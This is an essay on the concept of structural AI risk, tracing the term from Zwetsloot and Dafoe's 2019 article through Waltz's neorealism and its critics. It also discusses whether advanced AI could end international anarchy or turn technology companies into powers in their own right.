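# What "structure" means in structural AI risk: anarchy, incentives, institutions and markets

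## How the word "structural" entered the discussion of AI risk

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), structural risk is the danger of harm that comes from the situation in which people, companies and states build and use the technology. This harm can occur without a malicious user or a malfunctioning system. For example, two companies may each cut safety testing short because each fears the other will release a product first, although both would rather test for longer. The term goes back to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They took the word "structure" from the social sciences, where scholars have used it for generations without agreeing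 on what it means.

### Accidents and misuse

Until then, most discussion of AI risk had divided the risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. If the designer rewards it for an office free of mess, it may disable its vision so that it doesn't see any. In both cases the problem comes from how someone specified or trained the robot, and the remedy is better engineering. The paper lists the abuse of AI and AI's economic and social consequences as related topics for other researchers.

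Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined misuse at length. It considered only cases in which a person or organization deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security, such as automated phishing or drone attacks. It set aside threats that arise from the way actors without malicious aims respond to one another. For example, rival groups might each neglect safety to get ahead, or autonomous weapons might act so fast that nobody could stop a conflict from escalating. The report called such threats real and urgent but left them for further study. Dafoe was one of its 26 authors, and the Lawfare article took up these threats a year later.

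### The Lawfare article

Zwetsloot and Dafoe kept the two older categories, misuse and accidents. They defined misuse broadly, as the unethical use of AI, with malicious use as the clearest case, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. But they objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on the same step, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of those at fault. They argued that the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

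"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" uses "structure" for the causes further back in the chain that leads to harm. It says that technologies often create risk "by shaping the environment and incentives (the 'structure' of a situation)", which is the closest it comes to a definition. A few sentences later, it calls its perspective structural because it concerns what social scientists often call "structure", whereas the accident and misuse perspectives concern "agency", meaning what particular actors choose and do.

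Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrasted the structural perspective with the misuse and accident perspectives by asking what each would have a policymaker change. The misuse perspective focuses on changing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, and the accident perspective on making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Both expect that changing one agent's behavior would reduce the risk considerably. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote and that draws on a talk by Zwetsloot, explains that many different people might set off the avalanche, so preventing it by controlling them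 would require stopping every one.

According to the article, AI can change the structure in which people make decisions, and existing structures can change how people build and use AI.

To illustrate the first direction, Zwetsloot and Dafoe began with the outbreak of war in 1914. On a well-known but disputed reading, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and so helped to cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. AI might have a comparable effect on nuclear deterrence by making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's missiles and submarines, so that even a defensively minded state would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. In cyber operations, AI might help attackers more than defenders and strengthen the existing temptation to break into a rival's networks early. AI could also favor big companies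 and perhaps produce monopolies if it brings increasing returns to scale, displace workers if it makes capital a more attractive substitute for labor, and erode privacy if it makes personal data cheaper to collect and easier to sell.

Their main example of the second direction was a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive braking system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

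Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Nine months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators found that the driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so technical failure played a larger part than the article allowed. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. It also found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or soften it.

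This crash is a weak example by the article's own test, because one person acting differently would probably have changed the outcome. The example is stronger if it stands for a type of crash. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and another operator might well have become distracted too.

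The remedies in the article are collective. Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on companies through regulation and legal liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that no overarching legitimate authority exists to do the same between countries, so they recommended early work on shared norms and institutions. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival states sometimes establish them. They also wanted engineers and ethicists to be joined by social scientists and historians, who spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody wanted.

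The article discusses structure through a series of questions about whether a technology blurs the line between attack and defense, creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes competition look winner-take-all. It doesn't name a theorist of structure or adopt a single theory of it. A specialist in military strategy would recognize the first question as one about structure, and an economist would be more familiar with the other two.

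### From a perspective to a category

Within a few years, many writers treated the structural perspective as a third kind of risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe with introducing structural risks as a complement to accident and misuse. *How could AI governance go wrong*, an introductory talk given in Cambridge in February 2022, gives "structural or systemic risks" as one of three answers to its title question, alongside accident and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the three-way division but labels the categories misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the definition does not mention incentives.

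*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues against this shift. It treats structure primarily as a lens that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, the sensible question is how much structural causes matter to a given risk, and it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post also narrows the original 2019 wording by dropping "environment" and describing structural factors as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do something harmful.

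*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe also co-wrote, widens the term. It distinguishes structural risks from misuse, misalignment (a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes. It defines structural risks as harms from the dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour", one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This definition uses the 2019 test, but the paper adds two further criteria. A diagram describes structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault", and a later section describes them as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough to leave plenty of time for a response.

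These criteria can give different answers. An engineer who cuts a corner under pressure may be at fault even though any replacement would have cut it too. The difference between fault and cause had already come up in the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a January 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter read the post as expressing concern about negligence, which does not fit neatly under either accident or misuse. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, while "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns only what would lower the risk, not who deserves blame.

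### Structure, agency and levels of explanation

The term "structure" had long been poorly defined in social science when Zwetsloot and Dafoe borrowed it. In *A Theory of Structure* (1992), the historian William Sewell called it one of the field's most important and most elusive terms, and admitted that scholars find it embarrassingly hard to define without using the word itself. His more serious worry was that people who explain events by structure tend to picture it as hard and fixed, like the girders of a building, with human action as the outer skin. This picture reduces actors to "cleverly programmed automatons" and makes it difficult to explain how structures change.

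The sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose work Sewell set out to repair, had offered a way around this. Giddens held that structure and agency presuppose each other. Structures shape what people do, and people maintain or change structures by what they do. For example, speakers follow the grammar of a language, and the grammar lasts only because people keep speaking it. The avalanche comparison is weak here because companies that race each other keep up the pressure to race, whereas skiers do not make a slope steeper by crossing it.

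Another part of the vocabulary concerns levels of explanation. One can explain an event by the properties of an individual or by those of a larger whole to which the individual belongs. In *Social Explanation and Social Structure*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger writes that structural explanations do the latter, treating the thing to be explained as part of something larger that constrains its interdependent parts. She takes an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's 1981 work on explanation. A teacher decides in advance how many students will receive each grade, with a single A, and Mary gets it. One can explain her A at the level of the individual, because she wrote an excellent paper, or at the level of the class, because the teacher had fixed the number of As at one and hers was the best paper.

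The two answers are compatible because they address different questions. The quality of Mary's paper explains why she, rather than another student, got the A, and the grading rule explains why only one student did. Which answer is more useful depends on what one hopes to change. A student who wants the A should write a better paper, while anyone who wants more As has to change the rule. The example also shows the reasoning behind the one-agent test. If Mary had written a poor paper, another student would have received the A, and the number of As would have been the same.

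Some structures are less clearly defined than a grading rule. The philosopher of science Lauren Ross notes that social scientists apply the word to public policies, economic systems and social hierarchies. She proposes that such structures are explanatory because they act as causal constraints.

Incentives connect the two levels. An incentive is what an actor stands to gain or lose by a choice, and it is the usual way a situation affects behavior without forcing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Work was describing a choice whose appeal depends on what others do. A constraint can also operate without an incentive. Under Garfinkel's rule, one student gets the A even if nobody in the class cares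 about grades. The phrase "environment and incentives" therefore combines two things that a stricter theorist would separate.

Theorists who define structure strictly disagree about what it is, both across disciplines and within them. Alexander Wendt observed in *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987) that two schools of international politics both called themselves structural but meant different things. Neorealists think structure limits the choices of states that already exist, while world-system theorists think it produces the states themselves. For Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, structure is roughly the arrangement of states in the absence of any authority above them. Scholars of offense and defense add a more specific condition, whether attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Game theorists work with payoffs, which are what each player gains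 or loses under every combination of choices.

Economists are divided as well. Jackson notes in *Social Structure in Economic Theory* that social structure has never quite been a core concept in economics, but two branches of the field clearly use something like it. Specialists in industrial organization mean the number and relative size of the firms in a market and how hard it is to enter. Institutional economists mean the rules and norms that constrain behavior. This conflicts directly with usage in international relations, where the debate that Wendt describes in *Anarchy is what states make of it* uses "structure" to mean anarchy and the distribution of power, and contrasts it with institutions. Safety engineers write about how tightly the parts of a technical system depend on one another, a property that a system can have whatever its operators' incentives are.

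Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase is loose enough to cover most of these meanings, but which cases count as structural depends on the meaning chosen. The switched-off brake at Uber counts if structure means incentives, but not if it means the arrangement of states, which would also exclude monopoly, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. Which of these meanings, if any, did writers on AI governance borrow?

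## Waltz: structure as the arrangement of states

The strictest of these meanings comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wanted to explain why wars keep recurring among political units that have little else in common. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) observed that tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought. Explanations of particular wars also differ. Many historians blame the First World War on two closely matched alliances, and many blame the Second on the failure of some states to combine against an existing alliance. Waltz reasoned that if the supposed causes vary this much while wars keep recurring, some causes must lie outside the units and their dealings with one another. He located them in the structure of the system.

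### The three-part definition

Waltz held that a political system consists of interacting units and a structure. In chapter 5 of his 1979 book, he tried to define the structure without describing the units or anything they do. He started from the anthropologist S. F. Nadel's point that the "relation" between two people can mean either how they deal with each other or where they stand relative to each other. A captain outranks a private even if they have never spoken. Waltz counted only relative position as structure, and he described it in three steps.

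Waltz began with the ordering principle. Inside a country, the parts of the political system form a hierarchy, in which some have the right to command and others the duty to obey. States, by contrast, are formally equal, and no authority above them can make and enforce rules. Waltz called this anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. Its main consequence is self-help, meaning that a state has to provide for its own security because it has no police to call when it is in danger.

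Waltz also included the functions of the units in his description of domestic structure, because the parts of a hierarchy do different jobs. For example, British prime ministers depend on a majority in Parliament and usually reach office after long service there, whereas American presidents win office separately from Congress. Waltz argued that these arrangements produce lasting differences in how the two kinds of leader behave, whoever holds the job.

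Under anarchy, no superior assigns jobs to states, so each has to do roughly the same things for itself, such as making laws, collecting taxes and maintaining defenses. The United States does them on a much larger scale than Denmark, but Waltz regarded this as a difference in capability. He called states "like units" in this sense and left their functions out of his definition of international structure, because they cannot distinguish one such structure from another.

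The remaining part is the distribution of capabilities, or how much power each state has compared with the others. Waltz had promised to leave out the attributes of states, and power looks like one. He answered that although France's power is a fact about France, the distribution of power across all states is a fact about the system. In practice, he counted the great powers. A system with two is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar.

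Waltz expected the number of great powers to affect how states behave. When there are several, states struggle to judge who threatens whom and who should respond, so the main danger is miscalculation. Two great powers watch each other constantly and are more prone to overreaction. Waltz thought miscalculation was worse because it is more likely to end in a major war, while overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars.

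The definition leaves out attributes of states, such as their leaders, ideologies, forms of government and economic systems. It also leaves out interactions between states, such as trade, diplomacy, alliances and war. Waltz had to exclude both to avoid a circular argument, because if structure included what states do, it could not explain why they do it.

Waltz's definition of structure excludes alliances. Europe in 1914 had two opposing blocs, but he called it multipolar because each bloc contained several great powers of roughly equal strength. These allies depended on one another for their security. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Waltz contrasted this with 1956, when Britain and France intervened at Suez against the wishes of the United States. The United States could oppose its two main allies,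 and put heavy financial pressure on one of them, because its security depended on neither. Waltz attributed the difference to the number of great powers, not to the character of the governments.

### The analogy with a market

Waltz took the logic of his theory from economics. People and firms try to earn a living, and their dealings produce a market that none of them planned and that limits what each can do. Waltz argued that states looking after themselves likewise produce an international system that none of them intended.

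The market then comes between what people want and what they get. If every wheat farmer plants more to earn more, the harvest grows, the price falls and all of them may earn less. One farmer planting less would not have kept the price up. Waltz expected a similar result under anarchy, where each state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbors feel less safe, so they arm too. Such cases would pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test.

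Waltz named two mechanisms, selection and socialization, by which a structure such as a market can affect actors even though it has no will of its own. Selection works through success and failure. Waltz (1996) wrote in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* that in a competitive economy, everyone who catches mice will copy a better mousetrap, and firms that do not adapt go out of business. This happens whether or not the firms understand economics. Socialization works through pressure to conform. Waltz's example was the Bolsheviks, who came to power in Russia in 1917 preaching world revolution and flouting the customs of diplomacy. They soon needed the help of other states, and when Lenin sent his foreign minister to a conference in Genoa in 1922, he advised him to avoid big words.

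Robert Keohane criticized the analogy in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics* (1986), the opening essay of a volume on Waltz's theory. He pointed out that even some economists were unhappy with a theory of markets that ignored how firms actually make decisions. In another essay in the volume, he doubted that selection could have much effect among states, because states so rarely die. Waltz replied in the same volume that big firms in concentrated industries rarely die either, but their fortunes rise and fall, and others learn from this. He argued that a state may behave as it pleases, but will fare badly if its rivals make reasonably intelligent decisions.

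The reply limits what Waltz's theory can predict, and he accepted that limit. Economists can predict behavior precisely in a market with many small firms, where each has to take the price as given. In an oligopoly, where there are only a few large sellers, each can maneuver, and economists cannot predict with certainty what they will do. Waltz wrote in 1996 that oligopoly was the right comparison for international politics. Structure in his theory therefore pushes states in certain directions without determining what they do. The same caution would apply to a handful of AI companies. Competition may press all of them to shorten safety testing, but on Waltz's model a large company has some room to resist.

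Waltz also acknowledged a difference between markets and international politics. Firms compete under state laws that forbid them to sell unsafe food or shoot their competitors, while states compete with few such limits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remedies divide the same way, into domestic law and shared international norms.

### Two conflicts with the AI usage

Waltz wanted a precise concept of structure to replace looser terms, which he listed on page 80 of his 1979 book as "environment, situation, context, and milieu". Forty years later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained structure as the environment and incentives of a situation, using two of those four words.

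The difference affects what counts as a cause. In Waltz's theory, incentives are effects of structure. States have an incentive to arm because they live under anarchy, and the incentive may be stronger or weaker depending on how many great powers there are. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made incentives part of structure, so they can include pressures unrelated to the arrangement of states, such as an engineer's fear of a new chief executive. But a structural explanation in their sense can stop at the incentive, whereas Waltz would ask what produced it.

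The conflict over technology is more serious. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz distinguished changes of the international system from changes in it. He wrote that big changes in transportation, communication and warfare strongly affect how states interact, but occur at the unit level. He included the introduction of nuclear weapons, which he thought was the greatest such change in modern history and perhaps in all of history. States with nuclear weapons still live under anarchy and have to protect themselves.

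Waltz's definition excludes some of the leading examples of structural risk in the AI literature, including Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry about nuclear deterrence. If nuclear weapons did not change the structure of international politics, a better way of finding them would not either. The same is true of AI tools that favor attackers in cyber operations. The definition attributes these dangers to what states can do to one another rather than to how states are arranged, but it does not make the dangers less likely or less serious.

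AI could still change structure in Waltz's sense by altering the number of great powers or helping to bring states under a common authority. His theory also fits the other half of the structural perspective, which concerns how existing structures influence AI. Bob Work's forecast about autonomous weapons describes competing states imitating each other, as Waltz expected. Waltz's theory would count the pressure to build such weapons as structural, but not the weapons themselves.

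### The case for a narrow definition

Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons transformed relations between the great powers without changing the structure seems odd. His best defense of it is in his 1986 reply to his critics. He agreed that nuclear weapons had effects throughout the system, and he ranked them and the shift to bipolarity as the two biggest changes in international politics since the Second World War. But he denied that wide effects make a change structural. If the definition included everything that affects relations between states, it would have to cover weapons, ideologies and the property rights that John Ruggie had proposed to add. It would have no clear limit, and calling a cause structural would mean little more than that it was important.

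Keeping technology out of the definition of structure also lets analysts separate a technology's effects from what would have happened anyway. Waltz noted that great powers had for centuries fought more wars than minor states, but that after 1945 war was increasingly fought by poor and weak states. He credited nuclear weapons with this change. Yet the nuclear powers kept competing militarily, which he attributed to anarchy. If nuclear weapons were part of the structure, 1945 would mark the start of a new one, and it would be harder to explain why so much continued as before. Waltz saw the same continuity over much longer periods, finding similar patterns of politics in China's Warring States period and in the India of Kautilya, an ancient writer on statecraft.

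This reasoning would be useful for AI policy. Suppose two states race to build autonomous weapons because neither can trust the other to hold back. An agreement covering only those weapons might reduce a real danger, but the states would still distrust each other and might race to build something else. Someone who treats AI as part of the structure could easily expect a ban on the technology to end the rivalry.

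Waltz's defense has a weakness, however. He wrote that importance cannot decide what belongs in the definition, but he justified including power and excluding ideology by arguing that the behavior of states varies more with power, which is an argument from importance. He also conceded that nuclear weapons had greatly weakened a structural effect, so by the same standard they seem to belong in it too. He could answer that power determines where states stand in a self-help system and ideology does not. That would explain why a state's nuclear arsenal counts toward its power, but not how to treat a technology that changes what all states can do to one another, whatever their rank.

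### Interaction capacity

In *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), the international relations scholars Buzan, Jones and Little treated this kind of technology as part of a separate category, which they called "interaction capacity". They accepted much of Waltz's approach but thought he had divided causes too sharply between structure and units. Interaction capacity is the ability of the units in a system to move goods, people, armies and information among themselves. It depends on technology, such as ships and telegraphs, and on shared norms and organizations, such as those of diplomacy. They considered it systemic because it affects relations across the whole system, but not structural, because it does not describe how the units are arranged in relation to one another.

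Anarchy has little effect on states that can't reach each other. The Roman Empire and Han China had no common ruler, and each was the greatest power in its region. But neither could send an army against the other, so they didn't have to arm against each other. Faster transport and longer-range weapons later brought distant states within reach, though there was still no common authority above them. Under Waltz's definition, these two situations have the same structure, although only the second gives distant states a reason to fear each other.

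Interaction capacity fits some of the AI cases better than Waltz's categories do. If AI allows states to find and attack one another's networks within minutes, it changes the speed and reach of their interactions without necessarily changing the number of great powers. A writer could call this a systemic effect without claiming that AI has altered the structure. But the concept doesn't cover every case. Finding hidden submarines is dangerous because the side that strikes first might win, which depends more on the advantage of attack over defense than on how easily states can reach each other.

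A defender of Waltz can say that his theory allows the study of interaction capacity, since his system always included interacting units as well as a structure. In 1996 Waltz also distinguished a theory, which includes very little, from an analysis of a particular case, which has to include a great deal. Anyone who adds a factor to the theory must show how it works with the other elements, because a theory "is not a collection of variables." Interaction capacity partly meets this requirement because it helps specify when anarchy matters, but it does not by itself predict what states will do once they can reach each other.

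The label "unit level" is harder to defend because it suggests a fact about a particular state, such as its constitution, and the general speed of communication is not such a fact. Waltz included the distribution of capabilities in his definition of structure because it describes the system as a whole, and the technology available across a system seems to do so too. He could exclude technology on the grounds that it does not describe the position of states, but this would support Buzan and his co-authors' claim that some causes are neither structural nor properties of single units.

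### Donnelly's objections

Jack Donnelly, a political scientist at the University of Denver, rejects the three-part definition altogether. In *Rethinking political structures* (2009), he argued that Waltz's three elements cannot give an adequate account of political structures, even if presented better than Waltz did. He developed the criticism in a 2023 book on the structures of international societies.

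Donnelly denies that anarchy is an ordering principle, because the word means that a system has no government but doesn't describe how its members are organized. In the book's chapter *Ordering Principles*, Donnelly (2023) makes the same objection to hierarchy. Calling a system hierarchical means only that it has some ranking and some division of labor, which is true of many very different systems. Most international systems are both anarchic and hierarchical, because they have no government but still rank their members.

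Another chapter, *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* (2023), applies Waltz's definition to three simple anarchic systems: Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, systems of great powers, and immediate-return foragers, who eat their food soon after they obtain it. Donnelly concludes that the definition describes none of them well. The foragers are an especially difficult case for Waltz because they, like the people in Hobbes's state of nature, have no ruler and are roughly equal in power. His definition therefore gives the two groups nearly the same structure, even though Hobbes's people live in constant fear of one another and the foragers routinely share food.

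Waltz's theory assumes units that want to survive, and he claimed to find similar politics wherever political units compete freely. He never claimed that anarchy alone produces fear. A band that shares its food is not a system of freely competing units, so it does not refute the theory. But this defense makes competition a separate condition that anarchy does not guarantee. The absence of a world government therefore does not prove that states must race to build dangerous AI. One also has to show that they are competing over it and that each fears what will happen if it falls behind.

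Only some of the hierarchies that Donnelly describes are a problem for Waltz. *Beyond Anarchy* (2018), by Daniel Nexon and two co-authors, argues that the only kind that challenges the picture of states under anarchy is governance hierarchy, in which some actors govern others. A defender of Waltz can therefore accept that states differ greatly in wealth, prestige and strength. But the article also holds that governance hierarchies exist in world politics and overturn several standard ways of studying it, so this defense works only where the stronger state influences the weaker one without governing it.

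Donnelly also disputes the claim that states all perform the same functions. In *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities* (2023), he points out that Waltz himself gave the great powers a special role in managing international affairs. Waltz could answer that great powers do this because they are strong, and that no one has given them the job. In his 1986 reply, he drew on the sociologist Émile Durkheim to argue that functions really change only when the parts of a system stop duplicating one another's work and come to depend on one another as specialists. But some differences between states are formal. The United Nations Charter gives five states a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions, and they keep both even if their power declines.

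Donnelly objects to polarity as a measure, writing in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* that counting great powers is about as useful as describing a society's distribution of wealth by its number of billionaires. Two countries with ten billionaires each may differ enormously in how everyone else lives. Similarly, the number of great powers shows where capabilities are concentrated but not how the strong and the weak relate to each other. If AI made the two strongest states in a bipolar world far richer and better armed than all the others, that world would still count as bipolar.

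Waltz counted this way because he thought the most powerful states shape the conditions under which all the others act. His book argued that basing a theory of international politics on Malaysia and Costa Rica would be as ridiculous as basing a theory of oligopoly on the minor firms in an industry. This is a reasonable approach to studying how likely the great powers are to fight each other, which was Waltz's main concern, but a poor one for studying whether AI will let powerful states dominate weaker ones. Even economists who study oligopoly usually consider the relative size of firms as well as their number.

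Donnelly proposed replacing Waltz's three parts of structure with five. Three concern differentiation: how a system ranks its members, how it divides them without ranking them, and which types of actor it gives a privileged status. The fourth is norms and institutions, and the fifth is technology and geography. Under this framework, AI could be part of the structure of international politics without first changing the number of great powers. But the framework gives up much of the simplicity that Waltz valued. Because it counts both technology and institutions as structure, an analyst who blames structure for an AI arms race still has to say which part is responsible.

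## Whether advanced AI could end anarchy or add new kinds of units

Under Waltz's definition, there are few ways AI could transform international politics. A change in the number of great powers produces a new version of the same system. Only a change from anarchy to hierarchy would produce a different system, and he thought this had never happened in the history of modern states. In his 2000 article, Waltz wrote that after such a transformation the past would no longer serve as a guide, and international politics would no longer be international politics. Some writers expect advanced AI to cause a change that large by putting one ruler above all states or by turning companies into powers that rival states.

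### A single ruler

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

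AI could lead to a singleton in two steps. First, a breakthrough would put one state, company or coalition far ahead of the others. That leader would then use its superior technology to stop them from catching up, especially in the areas most important to its security. Bostrom added that the singleton might be permanent if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

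The second step is harder. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. One possible reason to expect a different outcome with AI is that AI can help build better AI, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

Waltz argued that when one state comes close to dominating the others, they arm themselves or combine against it. He thought this was why no state had ever turned the modern system into a hierarchy. In an election, politicians often rush to join the likely winner because the losers will still be safe afterwards, but states have no such assurance.

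This kind of balancing works only if states notice the danger while they can still act. A research project inside a company is harder to observe than an army massing on a border, and a lead might become decisive within months. But the largest AI models need enormous data centers, which rivals can find and sabotage, and spies can steal the models. Waltz's theory explains why other states would try to stop a would-be ruler, but not whether they would succeed.

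Bostrom's term "singleton" also covers more than Waltz's hierarchy does. It includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, even with no government over them. Waltz, by contrast, wrote that even if every state became a democracy, the structure would remain anarchic, because no state could be sure that today's friend would not be tomorrow's enemy. The same problem would arise if every government relied on AI advisers trained to hold the same values, because each government would still have to worry that another might retrain its own advisers.

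### Domination and authority

A state that conquered the world with AI would have power over everyone, but it might not have authority. In his 1979 book, Waltz wrote that in international politics authority "quickly reduces to a particular expression of capability". He meant that any authority some states seem to have over others comes from their strength and barely exists apart from it. On this reading, a state with an overwhelming lead in AI would hold an extreme share of the world's capabilities, but the system would still be anarchic.

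Another passage in the same book shows why that cannot be right in every case. Waltz described an effective government as one with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. By "legitimate" he meant that public agents are organized to prevent and counter private violence, so citizens need not prepare to defend themselves. He did not require citizens to approve of their government.

Suppose AI allowed one state to defeat all the others combined, but that state left them to settle their own quarrels. They would still have to arm against one another, so self-help and anarchy would continue. If the dominant state instead disarmed the others, taxed them and punished any that attacked a neighbor, they would no longer provide for their own security. By Waltz's standard for governments, anarchy would then be over, even if the other states hated their ruler.

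Legitimate hierarchy in the ordinary sense also requires that those who obey accept the ruler's right to command. People who accept that right may obey even a ruler too weak to force them. The US Supreme Court has no army, yet state governments usually comply with its decisions. An empire that rests on force alone can expect revolts as soon as the force fails. A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might never lose the power to force obedience, and then Waltz's reduction of authority to capability would apply to world government as well as to anarchy.

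Ending anarchy by domination would stop states from racing each other, but it would also remove some protections that rivalry provides. Bostrom pointed out that other states can overtake or invade a badly governed state, its people can emigrate, and it can learn from more successful neighbors. None of this would restrain a bad singleton. Someone who wants to reduce structural risk in Waltz's sense therefore can't assume that less anarchy means less danger.

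### A world authority by agreement

States could also create a common authority over AI before anyone wins. Bostrom argued that such an authority could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war, and share the benefits of new technology more fairly than a lone victor would. He noted that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each followed a world war, and he thought another catastrophe might speed up the process.

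*Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, John Ruggie's 1983 review of Waltz's book, explains Waltz's objection. To manage the system, such an agency must be able to control and protect its member states, but only those states can give it the means to do so. The more powerful it might become, the more reason they have to fight over who controls it, so they balance against one another instead of handing over authority. Waltz wrote that "necessities do not create possibilities," so a shared sense of doom does not remove the problem.

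The early history of nuclear weapons supports him. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activities and punish violators, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and expected America's friends to have a majority on the new body, and the plan failed.

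An authority over AI would need inspectors in data centers and some way to halt a forbidden training run. If a great power refused to comply, the other great powers would have to enforce the rules, and the authority would again depend on their capability. Waltz did not consider an agency that ran the most advanced AI itself. Such an agency would have a capability that its members lacked, which could make it less dependent on them. But its chips and power stations would be on some state's territory, and every government would have a strong motive to gain control of them.

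Waltz expected great powers to manage common problems better when there are fewer powers, so an agreement between two leading AI states might be easier to reach than one among six. Two states can agree to limit AI and inspect each other without putting anyone above them. That would be cooperation under anarchy, which Waltz never ruled out. Such an agreement would be a change in the system, and it might reduce the danger a good deal.

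### Companies as powers in their own right

Waltz's definition also assumes that states are the main units of international politics. The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks that technology companies have undermined this assumption. In GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he explained his 2021 argument that a few very large companies had gained enough power to take control over societies, economies and even national security away from states. He thought this could end the system of territorial sovereignty usually dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. He called the new order "technopolar", in contrast to orders with one, two or several great powers.

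Bremmer described three possible futures. Technology firms are in charge in two of them, and states regain control over a divided internet in the third. In 2025, he wrote a follow-up that he discussed in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. Its subtitle refers to a "frightening fusion" of technological and state power, which is a different worry from companies displacing governments.

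Spending figures partly support the original argument. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, federal spending on AI research outside defense came to about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, while private investors in the United States put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out military research and compares a research budget with investment of all kinds. Even so, private companies clearly do most of the work on a technology that governments consider vital to their power. The Council concludes that technology companies are becoming comparable to countries in power "in some respects".

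Waltz had answered a similar argument about multinational corporations in 1979. He agreed that states were not, and never had been, the only actors in international politics. But he defined a structure by its major actors, for the same reason he counted only great powers. States may leave companies alone for long periods, but they set the terms on which companies operate and rewrite those terms when something important is at stake. Waltz said a theory without states at its center would be needed only if other actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just some minor powers.

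A company can be richer than Denmark without being a unit in Waltz's sense, because it still relies on a state's courts, police and army, whereas a unit in a self-help system has to protect itself. The British East India Company came much closer to being a unit. It had a large army of its own and ruled much of India until the British government took over its territories in 1858.

Later work on technology companies gives states a larger role than Bremmer did in 2021. Anu Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, reports that prominent scholars describe the companies as "new governors" with novel forms of sovereignty. She adds that they have become central assets for governments, which need them for economic growth and national security and so hesitate to restrain them. Companies acting as assets change how much power each state has, which is a change in the system,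 while companies acting as governors might change the kinds of units that make it up. Bradford's account has elements of both, and the Council's treats the companies largely as a source of American power.

### The withdrawal order and the White House Accord

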